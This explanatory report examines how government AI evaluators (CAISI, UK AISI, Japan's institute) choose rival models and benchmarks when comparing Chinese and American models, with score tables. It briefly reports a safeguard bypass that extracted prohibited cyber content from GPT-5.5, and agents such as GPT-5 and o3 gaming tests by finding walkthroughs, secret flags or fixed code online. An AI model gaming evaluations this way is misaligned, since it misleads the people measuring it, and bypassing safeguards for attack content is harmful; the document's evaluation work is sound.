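# How government evaluators choose comparators when testing new AI models against rival systems

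## Who runs these tests and what a comparison consists of

Since September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested Chinese AI models against American ones and published the results. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Department of Commerce's measurement agency. Its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), does similar work on hacking ability. Most readers see the results summarized in one phrase about who is ahead and by how much. In May 2026, for example, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, about eight months behind the best American models, while DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months.

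The two numbers describe the same model and can differ without either side having made a mistake. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own score on one science test to check that it was running the model properly. But the gap between a model and its rivals depends on which rivals the tester chooses, which tasks it sets, under what conditions, and how it converts the scores into time. CAISI and DeepSeek made these choices differently. This report examines how government evaluators make them and how much the result depends on them.

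### The evaluators

The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025, according to NIST. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and the body became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) covers the history of that campaign. All the body's model comparisons so far carry the name CAISI, so this report uses that name.

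According to its own list of duties, CAISI is industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses "U.S. and adversary" systems, the adoption of foreign systems, possible backdoors in them, and the state of international AI competition. America's AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration launched in July 2025, directs CAISI to study frontier models from the People's Republic of China and publish evaluations of them, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The first evaluation appeared on 30 September 2025, and Lutnick said in the announcement that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind".

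This mandate gives CAISI a stake in the results, but that doesn't mean its numbers are slanted. Some of them don't support the official position. In May 2026, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than the closest American match on most of the tests for which it calculated costs. The mandate is easier to see in how the comparisons are designed. In every comparison it has published since the plan, CAISI has tested a Chinese model and used the leading American models as the baseline.

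UK AISI has tracked the hacking ability of leading models since 2023. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), it instead compares models that anyone can download with models that stay under their developers' control. It does so because once a downloadable model matches what the best controlled models could do some months earlier, attackers can have that ability without the developer's safeguards. Defenders have those months to prepare. The institute also tests controlled models on their own. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the institute's specialists probed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found one technique that got prohibited content out of the model on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied.

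The American grouping of models by country and the British grouping by whether they can be downloaded currently give similar results, because the strongest downloadable models are Chinese. OpenAI's gpt-oss is an exception because it is both American and downloadable. CAISI's first evaluation included it among the American reference models, while the British plan would group it with DeepSeek.

Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of the government's Information-technology Promotion Agency, has since joined in, publishing two comparisons of Chinese models in October 2026. The Japanese news article *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes both. The institute wants companies to use such results alongside the usual severity ratings when deciding which software flaws to fix first.

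### The vocabulary

A developer's models come in families, each with several versions. DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 and V4 Pro, for example, are separate releases from one developer, with different abilities. Evaluators can only test a specific version, so a headline about how "DeepSeek" performed refers to a single release.

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training has fixed. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, but a closed model is available only through its developer's service or the developer's partners. CAISI therefore downloads Chinese open-weight models and runs them on servers it controls, but it has to query OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services. It also needs the developers' cooperation to test versions without the filters applied to the public ones.

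A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Some are exams, such as GPQA-Diamond, which consists of multiple-choice science questions that most non-experts get wrong. Others, such as ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built, are closer to real work. In ExploitBench, a model receives a flawed build of V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and the patch that repairs the flaw. It must then write the most powerful attack it can. The benchmark includes 41 such flaws, and for each the scorer checks 16 separate achievements, from crashing the program to running code of the attacker's choosing.

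No model does that in a single reply. It has to run code, look at the result and try again. To do this it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and feeds the results back to it. A model working this way is called an agent. Its score depends on both the model and the scaffold, which complicates comparisons.

A comparator is a model that the tested model is measured against. CAISI calls it a "reference model". A "frontier model" usually means one of the most capable models in the world, but in CAISI's charts it means a model more capable than every earlier one from the same country. A Chinese model can therefore be a frontier model in those charts and still be much less capable than the best American models.

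### The steps of a comparison

An evaluator picks the model version to test, the rivals and the benchmarks, sets the running conditions, combines the scores and states a finding. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives enough detail to follow all six steps. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026.

Choosing which version of a model to test takes some judgment. Z.ai's model exists at two levels of numerical precision, and CAISI ran the lower one because Z.ai seems to serve that one to customers. It then reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that the lower precision had not seriously reduced performance. In its first DeepSeek evaluation, CAISI had tested three versions, of which V3.1 did best on ability and R1-0528 on security. Timing can also limit testing. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of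 Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and before its weights were due. Because of how the model was hosted, the two institutes ran only a selection of their cyber tests.

In its main results table, CAISI compared GLM-5.2's abilities with those of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. For security and safeguards, it dropped Mythos Preview and added two older Opus versions and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. One report can thus contain several sets of comparators, and a phrase like "U.S. models" may refer to different sets on different pages.

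CAISI then chose nine capability benchmarks: two each for hacking, software engineering and science, and three for mathematics. It used separate tests for security and safeguards.

The running conditions determine how long a model may work, which tools it can use and which filters apply. CAISI ran all the models in the same kind of scaffold, capped the amount of text each could read and write on most agent tasks, and had the American developers' outer filters switched off for the ability tests. Such settings can reverse a ranking, as the Japanese institute found when it ran Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench. The model first scored far below its predecessor, GLM-5.2. The logs showed that in 32 of the 41 tasks GLM-5.3 had never called the tool that scores an attack, so any working attack it had written earned nothing. The institute changed three settings that govern how the scaffold handles a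 model's reasoning and ran both models again. GLM-5.3 then scored well above GLM-5.2, and above Opus 4.8 too. The institute could not say which of the three changes had caused the reversal.

The evaluator then has a table of percentages, in which the tested model may lead a rival on one benchmark and trail it on another. CAISI reduces the table to one ability estimate per model, using a statistical method from exam marking that treats models as students and tasks as questions. UK AISI uses a more direct method. It looks for the closed model with a comparable success rate and counts the months between the two models' release dates.

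A comparison ends with a finding, which can refer to models that aren't in the main results table. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 and about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6. Neither of those models is in the report's main table. Both come from the larger pool of 35 models that CAISI used to fit its charts. Similarly, CAISI likened DeepSeek V4 Pro to GPT-5 after listing DeepSeek's scores beside those of three American models other than GPT-5.

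The hacking comparison, at least, has an independent check. UK AISI used its own tasks to test GLM-5.2 and also matched the model to Opus 4.6 on short exercises, but only to the older Opus 4.5 on long simulated attacks against a company network. Two institutes using different tasks chose the same comparator for short tasks, which is a fair reason to trust that match.

### The comparisons published so far

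In its second evaluation in the series, CAISI compared Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, with American models and the DeepSeek versions it had already tested. The GLM-5.2 report is dated 8 July 2026, but NIST (2026) released it on 17 July. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI ranked GLM-5.3 first in hacking ability among open-weight models. That paper is by researchers at Anthropic, a company with an obvious interest in the matter.

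| Published | Evaluator | Tested model | Comparators | Subjects measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | CAISI, announced by NIST | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | General ability, including hacking and software engineering; cost; agent hijacking; jailbreaking; Chinese Communist Party narratives; adoption |
| 12 December 2025 | CAISI | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5, gpt-oss, Opus 4; DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1; Qwen3-Next-80B for censorship | Hacking, software engineering, science and knowledge, mathematics; censorship; adoption |
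| 1 May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | Hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning, mathematics; cost |
| 17 July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro; also Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 for security and safeguards | Hacking, software engineering, science and knowledge, mathematics; agent hijacking; safeguards |
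| July 2026 | UK AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex, Sonnet 4.5 | Hacking: short tasks and simulated networks; cost |
| 23 July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2; leading US closed models | Hacking: writing attacks and a simulated network; safeguards during those tests |
| 17 September 2026 | CAISI, as described by Fasano and colleagues | GLM-5.3 | Other open-weight models | Hacking |
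| 2 October 2026 | Japan's AI Safety Institute, as described by 日本時事新聞 | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 | Hacking: writing attacks |
| 30 October 2026 | Japan's AI Safety Institute, as described by 日本時事新聞 | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2, Opus 4.8 | Hacking: writing attacks |

The evaluations have narrowed from subjects as varied as mathematics and propaganda in CAISI's first to only hacking from Kimi K3 onwards. Moonshot's hosting partly explains this in K3's case. Another likely reason is that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in April 2026, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had ever measured, and governments wanted to know how soon open-weight models would follow. The eight-month figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro, from May, covers five subjects, while the September assessment of GLM-5.3 covers one, so the later result can't be treated as an update of the earlier one.

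The comparison models have changed just as quickly. Every American model in the table comes from OpenAI or Anthropic, but none of the four that CAISI used in September 2025 are among the three it listed beside DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July 2026, and by 23 July GLM-5.2 was itself the open-weight comparator for Kimi K3.

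## How the rival models are chosen

An evaluator's choice of rivals can make a model look strong or weak. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, it published the model's scores on eight benchmarks beside those of two OpenAI models, the closed GPT-5 and the open-weight gpt-oss. Kimi K2 Thinking scored lower than GPT-5 on seven of the eight and higher than gpt-oss on seven of the eight. Both comparisons are fair. The one with GPT-5 shows how close Moonshot had come to the best American models, and the one with gpt-oss is more useful to a reader who wants a model to download and run.

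### The jobs a comparator can do

A government that wants to know whether its country is ahead should use the strongest models it can get as comparators. A company building a product may not need the strongest model if a cheaper one does the work, so it will want to see rivals of about the same price or size. If it also has to keep its data on its own servers, its real alternatives are other open-weight models. Anyone measuring how fast a developer is improving needs that developer's previous model.

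CAISI rarely states which of these purposes a comparator serves, but readers can usually tell from how it uses the model in its findings.

| Tested model | Marks the American frontier | Stands for a price or size class | Shows progress over a predecessor | Represents rival open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 (September 2025) | GPT-5, Opus 4 | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 | gpt-oss |
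| Kimi K2 Thinking (December 2025) | GPT-5, Opus 4 | – | – | gpt-oss; DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026) | GPT-5.5, Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | – | – |
| GLM-5.2 (July 2026) | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | – | – | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026, with UK AISI) | "Most cyber-capable U.S. models" | – | – | GLM-5.2 |

The sorting is rough because a model can serve more than one purpose. In September 2025, CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 and R1-0528 in their own right, but their scores also showed how much V3.1 had improved on them. By December, CAISI used them as rivals to a model from another Chinese company. GPT-5 mini's purpose is clear only from the cost results. NIST's announcement mentioned an unnamed American model that cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best, and Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified it as GPT-5 mini.

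From December 2025 on, CAISI's results tables include no earlier model from the same developer. The table for V4 Pro has no earlier DeepSeek model and the one for GLM-5.2 has no earlier GLM, so readers can't see from either how much the developer had improved. The combined scores behind CAISI's charts cover more models than the tables do. According to the Korean news outlet Digital Today, V4 Pro scored about 200 points higher than Kimi K2.5, a Moonshot model that is missing from the results table. On CAISI's scale, 200 points means about three times the odds of solving a given task. But Kimi K2.5 is a competitor's model, so this gap doesn't show how much DeepSeek had improved either. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's own technical paper on the model, does compare V4 Pro with the company's earlier V3.2, on search questions.

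Japan's AI Safety Institute tested GLM-5.3 mainly to compare it with its predecessor, GLM-5.2. On 2 October 2026 the institute had reported, based on GLM-5.2, that the ability to write advanced attack code had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. But Z.ai had already released GLM-5.3 in August, and others were reporting that it was much better at hacking, so the institute repeated the measurement. 日本時事新聞 reports that GLM-5.3 averaged 8.34 points out of 16 on ExploitBench after the institute corrected its settings, compared with 3.37 for GLM-5.2 and 5.22 for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. GLM-5.3 reached the most advanced stage of attack on eight of the 41 tasks, while GLM-5.2 did not reach it on any.

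The comparison with GLM-5.2 shows how much Z.ai improved in a single release. The comparison with Opus 4.8 is easier to misread, because Opus 4.8 had the lowest ExploitBench score of the three American models in the table in CAISI's July report. It scored 38.1%, while Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. A Chinese model could therefore overtake Opus 4.8, a strong model, and still be well behind the best American one.

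Comparing a new model with its predecessor was normal practice when the American and British institutes began working together. In late 2024 they jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet against the earlier version and OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. Later that year they tested OpenAI's o1 against o1-preview, GPT-4o and both versions of Sonnet. All of these models were American. Comparing a model with its predecessor suits an evaluator that wants to know what a new release adds to existing risks. CAISI's current reports focus more on which country is ahead, and for that question the best foreign rival matters more than the previous version.

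### What the evaluators disclose about their choices

In its 2026 reports, CAISI gives no rule for choosing the models in its capability tables. The only selection rule it gives, in the V4 Pro evaluation, is for the model it used to compare costs. When NIST announced the first DeepSeek evaluation, it named four American models without explaining why CAISI had chosen them.

CAISI wrote in a disclaimer to the full DeepSeek report, quoted by the government technology news site MeriTalk, that including a model "does not imply recommendation or endorsement" and is not a claim that the model is superior to any other. So when NIST refers to the "best U.S. model" in that evaluation, it can only mean the best of the four that CAISI tested.

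CAISI defines its selection of models more clearly in the charts than in the tables. In the GLM-5.2 charts, it fits the trend lines through each country's frontier models, starting with o1, and models qualify as frontier by their scores. But CAISI also decides which models to test, and a developer whose models it never tests cannot set the frontier. It does not explain how it chose the 35 models in the overall chart.

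In the V4 Pro evaluation, CAISI reports that it "pre-committed" to its set of benchmarks, meaning that it chose them before seeing the results. It does not say that it chose the rival models in advance.

UK AISI says it chose the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro because of "their candidacy to lead open weight cyber capability" when they came out. It did not select the closed rivals in advance. On 70 short hacking tasks, it matched GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both about four months older. On the same tasks, it matched V4 Pro to Opus 4.5, which is about five months older.

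This approach leaves evaluators less room to pick a convenient rival, because the scores determine which model is used. The result still depends on which closed models the institute has tested and on how close two scores must be to count as comparable. UK AISI checked the matches on the short tasks by raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word) and using its full set of 96 tasks. The matching models stayed the same.

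Matching works less well when no comparator performs at about the same level as the new model. In UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network, V4 Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and which UK AISI describes as below the hacking frontier. V4 Pro must therefore have been at least seven months behind the frontier on this test, and probably more. UK AISI's summary says both open-weight models are four to seven months behind, but on the network attack that range fits only GLM-5.2.

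For the Kimi K3 test a few weeks later, UK AISI and CAISI chose GLM-5.2 as the open-weight comparator because, they said, it was the most hacking-capable open-weight model as of June 2026. In the same simulated attack, which has 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" reached 28.5 as a group. The institutes don't list the models in that group in their text, so a reader can't tell how far Kimi K3 was from any particular American model.

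### The missing developers

No model from Google, xAI or Meta appears in the results tables CAISI has published in this series, and CAISI gives no reason in its 2026 reports. Google's absence is the most noticeable because DeepSeek itself treated Google as a leading rival. In *DeepSeek-V4*, the company used Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro as the comparator for functional and creative writing in Chinese.

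Access might explain part of this, since CAISI needs a developer's cooperation to test a model without its outer filters. But CAISI ran the GLM-5.2 security and safeguard tests on publicly available configurations, and the American models in those tests also came only from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The effect of leaving out an American model depends on whether a result uses the best American score or pools several models. Adding a model can raise the best American score on a benchmark but can't lower it. If Google had a stronger model than those CAISI tested, leaving it out made the Chinese model look closer to the American best than it was. A pooled result can rise or fall when a model is added. NIST compared DeepSeek's responses to malicious requests, and its repetition of Chinese Communist Party narratives, with figures for the U.S. reference models as a group. MeriTalk pointed out that the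 group did not include xAI's Grok, which others had found producing misinformation and hateful language. Adding a fifth American model with weaker safeguards could have made the group look worse.

CAISI's 2026 tables also include no American open-weight models, although both of its 2025 evaluations included gpt-oss. A likely explanation comes from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which found in its report on Chinese AI models that the United States "lacks a competitive open-weight alternative" at the price and performance that the market demands. Comparing GLM-5.2 with an aging gpt-oss would have revealed little about how good GLM-5.2 was. But without gpt-oss, every American model in the 2026 tables is closed and every Chinese one is open-weight, so readers can't separate the effect of the country from the effect of the release policy. Some of the gap may exist because companies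 that keep their models closed can charge more for them and spend more on the next one.

### How much the choice changes the GLM-5.2 result

The effect can be calculated from CAISI's table for GLM-5.2. In SWE-Bench Verified, a public test, a model has to fix 489 real problems from open-source software projects. In PortBench, a non-public test that CAISI built, a model rewrites a command-line tool in a different programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 75.3 on SWE-Bench Verified and 41.7 on PortBench. The table below gives its distance from each of the four comparators in percentage points, with a minus sign where GLM-5.2 was behind.

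| Comparator | SWE-Bench Verified score | GLM-5.2's distance | PortBench score | GLM-5.2's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 89.6 | −14.3 | 80.1 | −38.4 |
| Opus 4.8 | 87.1 | −11.8 | 60.7 | −19.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0 | −5.7 | 78.0 | −36.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6 | +1.7 | 43.8 | −2.1 |

On SWE-Bench Verified, GLM-5.2 ranged from 14.3 points behind to 1.7 points ahead, depending on the rival. On PortBench, it trailed all four rivals by 2.1 to 38.4 points.

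GLM-5.2 scored slightly higher than V4 Pro on one benchmark and slightly lower on the other, but these differences are so small that the two models could be equally good at software engineering. On SWE-Bench Verified, CAISI gives an uncertainty of 2.0 points for GLM-5.2 and 2.8 for V4 Pro. On PortBench, the uncertainties are 4.5 and 5.4 points.

The choice matters even among the American models, which all serve to mark the frontier. If CAISI had used only GPT-5.5, GLM-5.2 would look fairly close to the frontier at fixing software problems (SWE-Bench Verified) but far behind at porting tools (PortBench). It would look moderately behind at both if CAISI had used only Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 has the lowest score of the three American models on SWE-Bench Verified, but is only about two points below the top score on PortBench. No single model marks the frontier on every benchmark, so CAISI was right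 to list several.

Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in capability when the models use similar amounts of text. CAISI replied that GLM-5.2 was significantly less capable than even the older Opus 4.6 on a software-engineering benchmark CAISI had built. In CAISI's May results, Opus 4.6 scored 79% on SWE-Bench Verified and 60% on PortBench. Using Opus 4.6 as the comparator instead of Opus 4.8 shrinks GLM-5.2's deficit on SWE-Bench Verified from about 12 points to about 4, but its deficit on PortBench stays at 18 or 19 points.

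Even when the benchmarks are combined into one score, how well a model appears to do depends on which rival it is compared with. In the V4 Pro evaluation, CAISI gave DeepSeek's model 800 points on its overall scale, Opus 4.6 999 and GPT-5.5 1,260. By CAISI's conversion, Opus 4.6 had about three times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task, and GPT-5.5 had about 14 times its odds. V4 Pro was slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 mini, which scored 749.

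The choice of comparator matters much less when every model does well. On SMT 2025, a set of high school competition mathematics problems, the four rivals scored between 95.0 and 98.7, and GLM-5.2 scored 97.8. Comparing GLM-5.2 with any of the four would show that the two models are about equally good at those problems.

### Whether a restricted model belongs in the comparison

Between May and July 2026, CAISI seems to have changed its mind about including models that are not publicly released. One such model is Mythos Preview, which Anthropic made available only to selected organizations. The caption of the V4 Pro chart refers to the most capable "publicly released" models from each country, and the table leaves out Mythos Preview, although it dates from April. The caption of the GLM-5.2 chart omits the words "publicly released", and the table includes Mythos Preview. CAISI does not explain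 the change. It still makes the distinction in one place, where it finds GLM-5.2 less capable at hacking than "publicly released models" and names only Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

The restricted model belongs in the table when the goal is to track what a country can do. Some American organizations can use it to find and repair flaws, and its results give defenders an idea of what downloadable models may be able to do later. Leaving it out because access is restricted would understate what the most capable American models can do.

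A company choosing a model is in another position. It can't buy Mythos Preview, so it needs to know how GLM-5.2 compares with the best model it can buy. Removing Mythos Preview from the table shows how much that changes:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2's distance from the best American model | Distance without Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | −35.8 | −19.3 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | −31.2 | −31.2 |
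| PortBench | −38.4 | −36.3 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | −14.3 | −11.8 |

Leaving out Mythos Preview changes nothing on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking puzzles, because GPT-5.5 had the best score anyway. The software results barely change. But on ExploitBench, where models write working attacks, the gap falls by almost half. This result depends most on including Mythos Preview, and it is also one of the most politically sensitive, because writing attacks is the ability governments have worried about most since April. Even the right-hand column doesn't quite show what a customer would get, since the American scores come from versions without the outer filters.

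The national comparison is also uneven, because CAISI can test an unreleased American model if the developer cooperates but has no comparable way to test an unreleased Chinese one. Once the table includes Mythos Preview, CAISI is comparing the best American model it can access, released or not, with the best publicly available Chinese model. The true gap between the two countries' laboratories could be smaller than the measured one if Chinese companies also have stronger models that they have not released.

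### Whether the choices favor American industry

CAISI's duties include representing American interests abroad and helping to "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. That gives CAISI a motive to pick rival models that make American ones look good, and it is open to the charge of doing so because it hasn't published the reasons for its choices.

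An early complaint, from the computing news site Tom's Hardware (2025), was that CAISI's first evaluation "crucially" left out DeepSeek V3.2. DeepSeek had released that version in the same week that CAISI published its results, so CAISI had hardly any time to test it. The Chinese models CAISI has evaluated since then were strong ones by its own account. It described Kimi K2 Thinking as the most capable Chinese model at its release, V4 Pro as the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable open-weight model from any country when it came out.

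CAISI also publishes comparisons that American models lose. In its December 2025 table, Kimi K2 Thinking scores 93.1 on SMT 2025 and GPT-5 scores 91.8. In the same table, gpt-oss scores lower than DeepSeek V3.1 on six of the eight benchmarks. CAISI could have left gpt-oss out if it only wanted to make American industry look good. In the July 2026 table, GLM-5.2 scores slightly higher than both Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 on SMT 2025.

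The bias is easier to find in the summaries than in the choice of models. NIST opened its September 2025 announcement by saying that DeepSeek's models "lag behind U.S. models" in performance. Further down, it reported the narrower finding that the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. MeriTalk then reported that the three DeepSeek models had fallen behind the four American ones "across almost every benchmark", which is a different claim. In the eight-benchmark table that CAISI published that December, GPT-5 beat V3.1 on all eight, but Opus 4 was behind V3.1 on three and gpt-oss was behind it on six. NIST had generalized a result about the best models to American models as a whole, and MeriTalk repeated the generalization.

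Readers can use CAISI's published scores to calculate the gap between the tested model and a different rival in the table, but the scores don't show which models CAISI considered and left out. CAISI has already addressed similar suspicions about its choice of benchmarks by committing to them before it had the results. It could do the same for comparators by stating in advance, for instance, that it will include the highest-scoring available model from each major American developer, along with the tested model's own predecessor.

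## How the set of benchmarks is chosen

CAISI tested DeepSeek's models on 19 benchmarks in September 2025. Thirteen measured performance, and the others covered subjects such as security and censorship. Some were public, and others were private benchmarks that CAISI had built with universities and other federal agencies, according to NIST. CAISI has used a different set of performance benchmarks for each later evaluation. Changing the set can narrow or widen the measured gap between a Chinese model and its American rivals, even when the models stay the same.

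CAISI's results table for Kimi K2 Thinking, in December 2025, had eight performance benchmarks. Its table for DeepSeek V4 Pro, in May 2026, had nine, but only four were in the December table. CAISI dropped two hacking tests and two general knowledge exams. It added new tests of hacking, software engineering and science, another set of mathematics problems, and ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning.

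The GLM-5.2 table in July 2026 also had nine benchmarks. CAISI had added ExploitBench and dropped ARC-AGI-2, the only test of abstract reasoning, so its five subjects became four. In its report, CAISI gives no reason for either change.

The tables also leave out some of the benchmarks behind the overall results. CAISI based its overall chart for GLM-5.2 on 15 benchmarks: the nine in the table and six it calls historical. One of the six is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. Keeping the old benchmarks helps CAISI put models from 2025 on the same scale as newer ones. But the report doesn't list any scores for the six, so readers can't tell how much they affect the result.

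### What the tests involve

The table below describes the nine benchmarks in the GLM-5.2 report, followed by ARC-AGI-2. The last column gives the lowest and highest scores, in percent, among the models in CAISI's table. The ARC-AGI-2 scores come from the V4 Pro evaluation and cover the three models with scores on that benchmark.

| Benchmark | What a model does | Who built it | Public? | Score range |
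|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solves 285 hacking puzzles | CAISI, from Arizona State University's collection | Yes | 32–70.5 |
| ExploitBench | Writes attacks on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | Carnegie Mellon researchers | Yes | 21.4–57.2 |
| PortBench | Rewrites command-line tools in another programming language | CAISI | No | 41.7–80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixes 489 reported problems in open-source software | OpenAI | Yes | 73.6–89.6 |
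| FrontierScience | Answers science olympiad problems | OpenAI | Yes | 73.5–83.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Answers graduate-level multiple-choice science questions | New York University researchers | Yes | 90.4–95.5 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Solves 30 high school competition problems | CAISI, from a mock exam | Yes | 97.1–100 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Solves 55 high school competition problems | CAISI, from the PUMaC contest | Yes | 95.5–97.7 |
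| SMT 2025 | Solves 58 high school competition problems | CAISI, from the Stanford Math Tournament | Yes | 95.0–98.7 |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Works out the hidden rule in visual puzzles | ARC Prize Foundation | No | 46–79 |

CAISI grades PortBench by running test cases that the model hasn't seen. It reports the highest percentage of those cases that the rewritten tool passed, so a partly working copy earns partial credit. *RepoMod-Bench* (2026), which presents a similar benchmark, explains that command-line tools suit this sort of test because they have a standard interface. The same tests therefore work on the original and the copy, whatever language each is written in. The paper also warns that agents that can see the tests may memorize them and score well without understanding the program, which is a good reason for CAISI to hide its own.

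CTF-Archive-Diamond consists of "capture the flag" challenges, the puzzles that hackers solve in competitions. The solver has to break into software, or analyze how it works, to find a secret string of text. Scoring is easy because the string is either right or wrong. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the 285 challenges and estimated its 32% score from those.

Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation publishes some of its puzzles and withholds others. CAISI used the "semi-private" set, which the public can't see but a limited number of outside organizations may have seen. CAISI also averages the scores differently from the foundation, so its 46% for V4 Pro isn't comparable with the foundation's official scores.

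### When every model scores well

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. The three mathematics sets are saturated. In the GLM-5.2 report, all five models score between 95% and 100% on all three. OTIS-AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, more than the 2.9-point gap between the best and worst models. That gap is about one problem on PUMaC 2024 and two on SMT 2025. By contrast, the same five models' scores span 38 points on PortBench.

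Differences this small can easily come from something other than mathematical ability. CAISI ran the mathematics sets with a prompt from Z.ai that specifies the answer format, and found that scores were 5% to 10% lower without it, a larger effect than the choice among these five models.

In CAISI's December 2025 table, scores on OTIS-AIME 2025 ranged from 58.3 for DeepSeek R1 to 91.9 for GPT-5. By July, every score in the table was above 91.9.

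Saturated tests make a weak model look closer to a strong one than it is. In December, R1 scored 2.3 points below GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, but 57 points below it on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. CAISI had good reason to drop MMLU-Pro from its later tables, since all seven models scored between 85 and 91, too close together to show much about which was ahead. But replacing easy tests with hard ones widens the measured gap even if the models stay the same, so the gaps in different CAISI tables aren't directly comparable.

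Four benchmarks appear in all three tables: SWE-Bench Verified, GPQA-Diamond, SMT 2025 and OTIS-AIME 2025. By July 2026, only SWE-Bench Verified still had more than about five points between the highest and lowest scores, so the tables offer little basis for direct comparison.

### When models may have seen the answers

Contamination means that test tasks or their answers were in a model's training data. A contaminated model can score well by remembering answers, which overstates how well it would do on new problems. The mathematics sets come from contests held in 2024 and 2025, so developers could easily have collected the problems and solutions before training their 2026 models. The flaws used in ExploitBench all date from after 2023, but they could also be in the training data of models trained in 2026.

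An agent with internet access can also look up an answer during the test. CAISI calls this "solution contamination" and searched its own logs for it in 2025. On Cybench, which has 40 tasks, it found three cases of GPT-5 and one of OpenAI's o3 solving a puzzle by finding a walkthrough or the secret string online. On SWE-Bench Verified, it found two cases in which o3 had read a newer version of the software that already contained the fix. It found no successful cheating of either kind by DeepSeek models, so the cheating it found raised only American models' scores. However, CAISI judged that successful cheating was relatively rare on most of its benchmarks.

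A lower score on a private test than on a public one could be a sign of contamination, meaning that the model was trained on the public test. DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 74% on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, and 44% on PortBench, which isn't. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini fell by a similar amount, from 73% to 41%, so the drop alone doesn't set DeepSeek's model apart. If contamination explains V4 Pro's public score, it probably explains GPT-5.4 mini's too.

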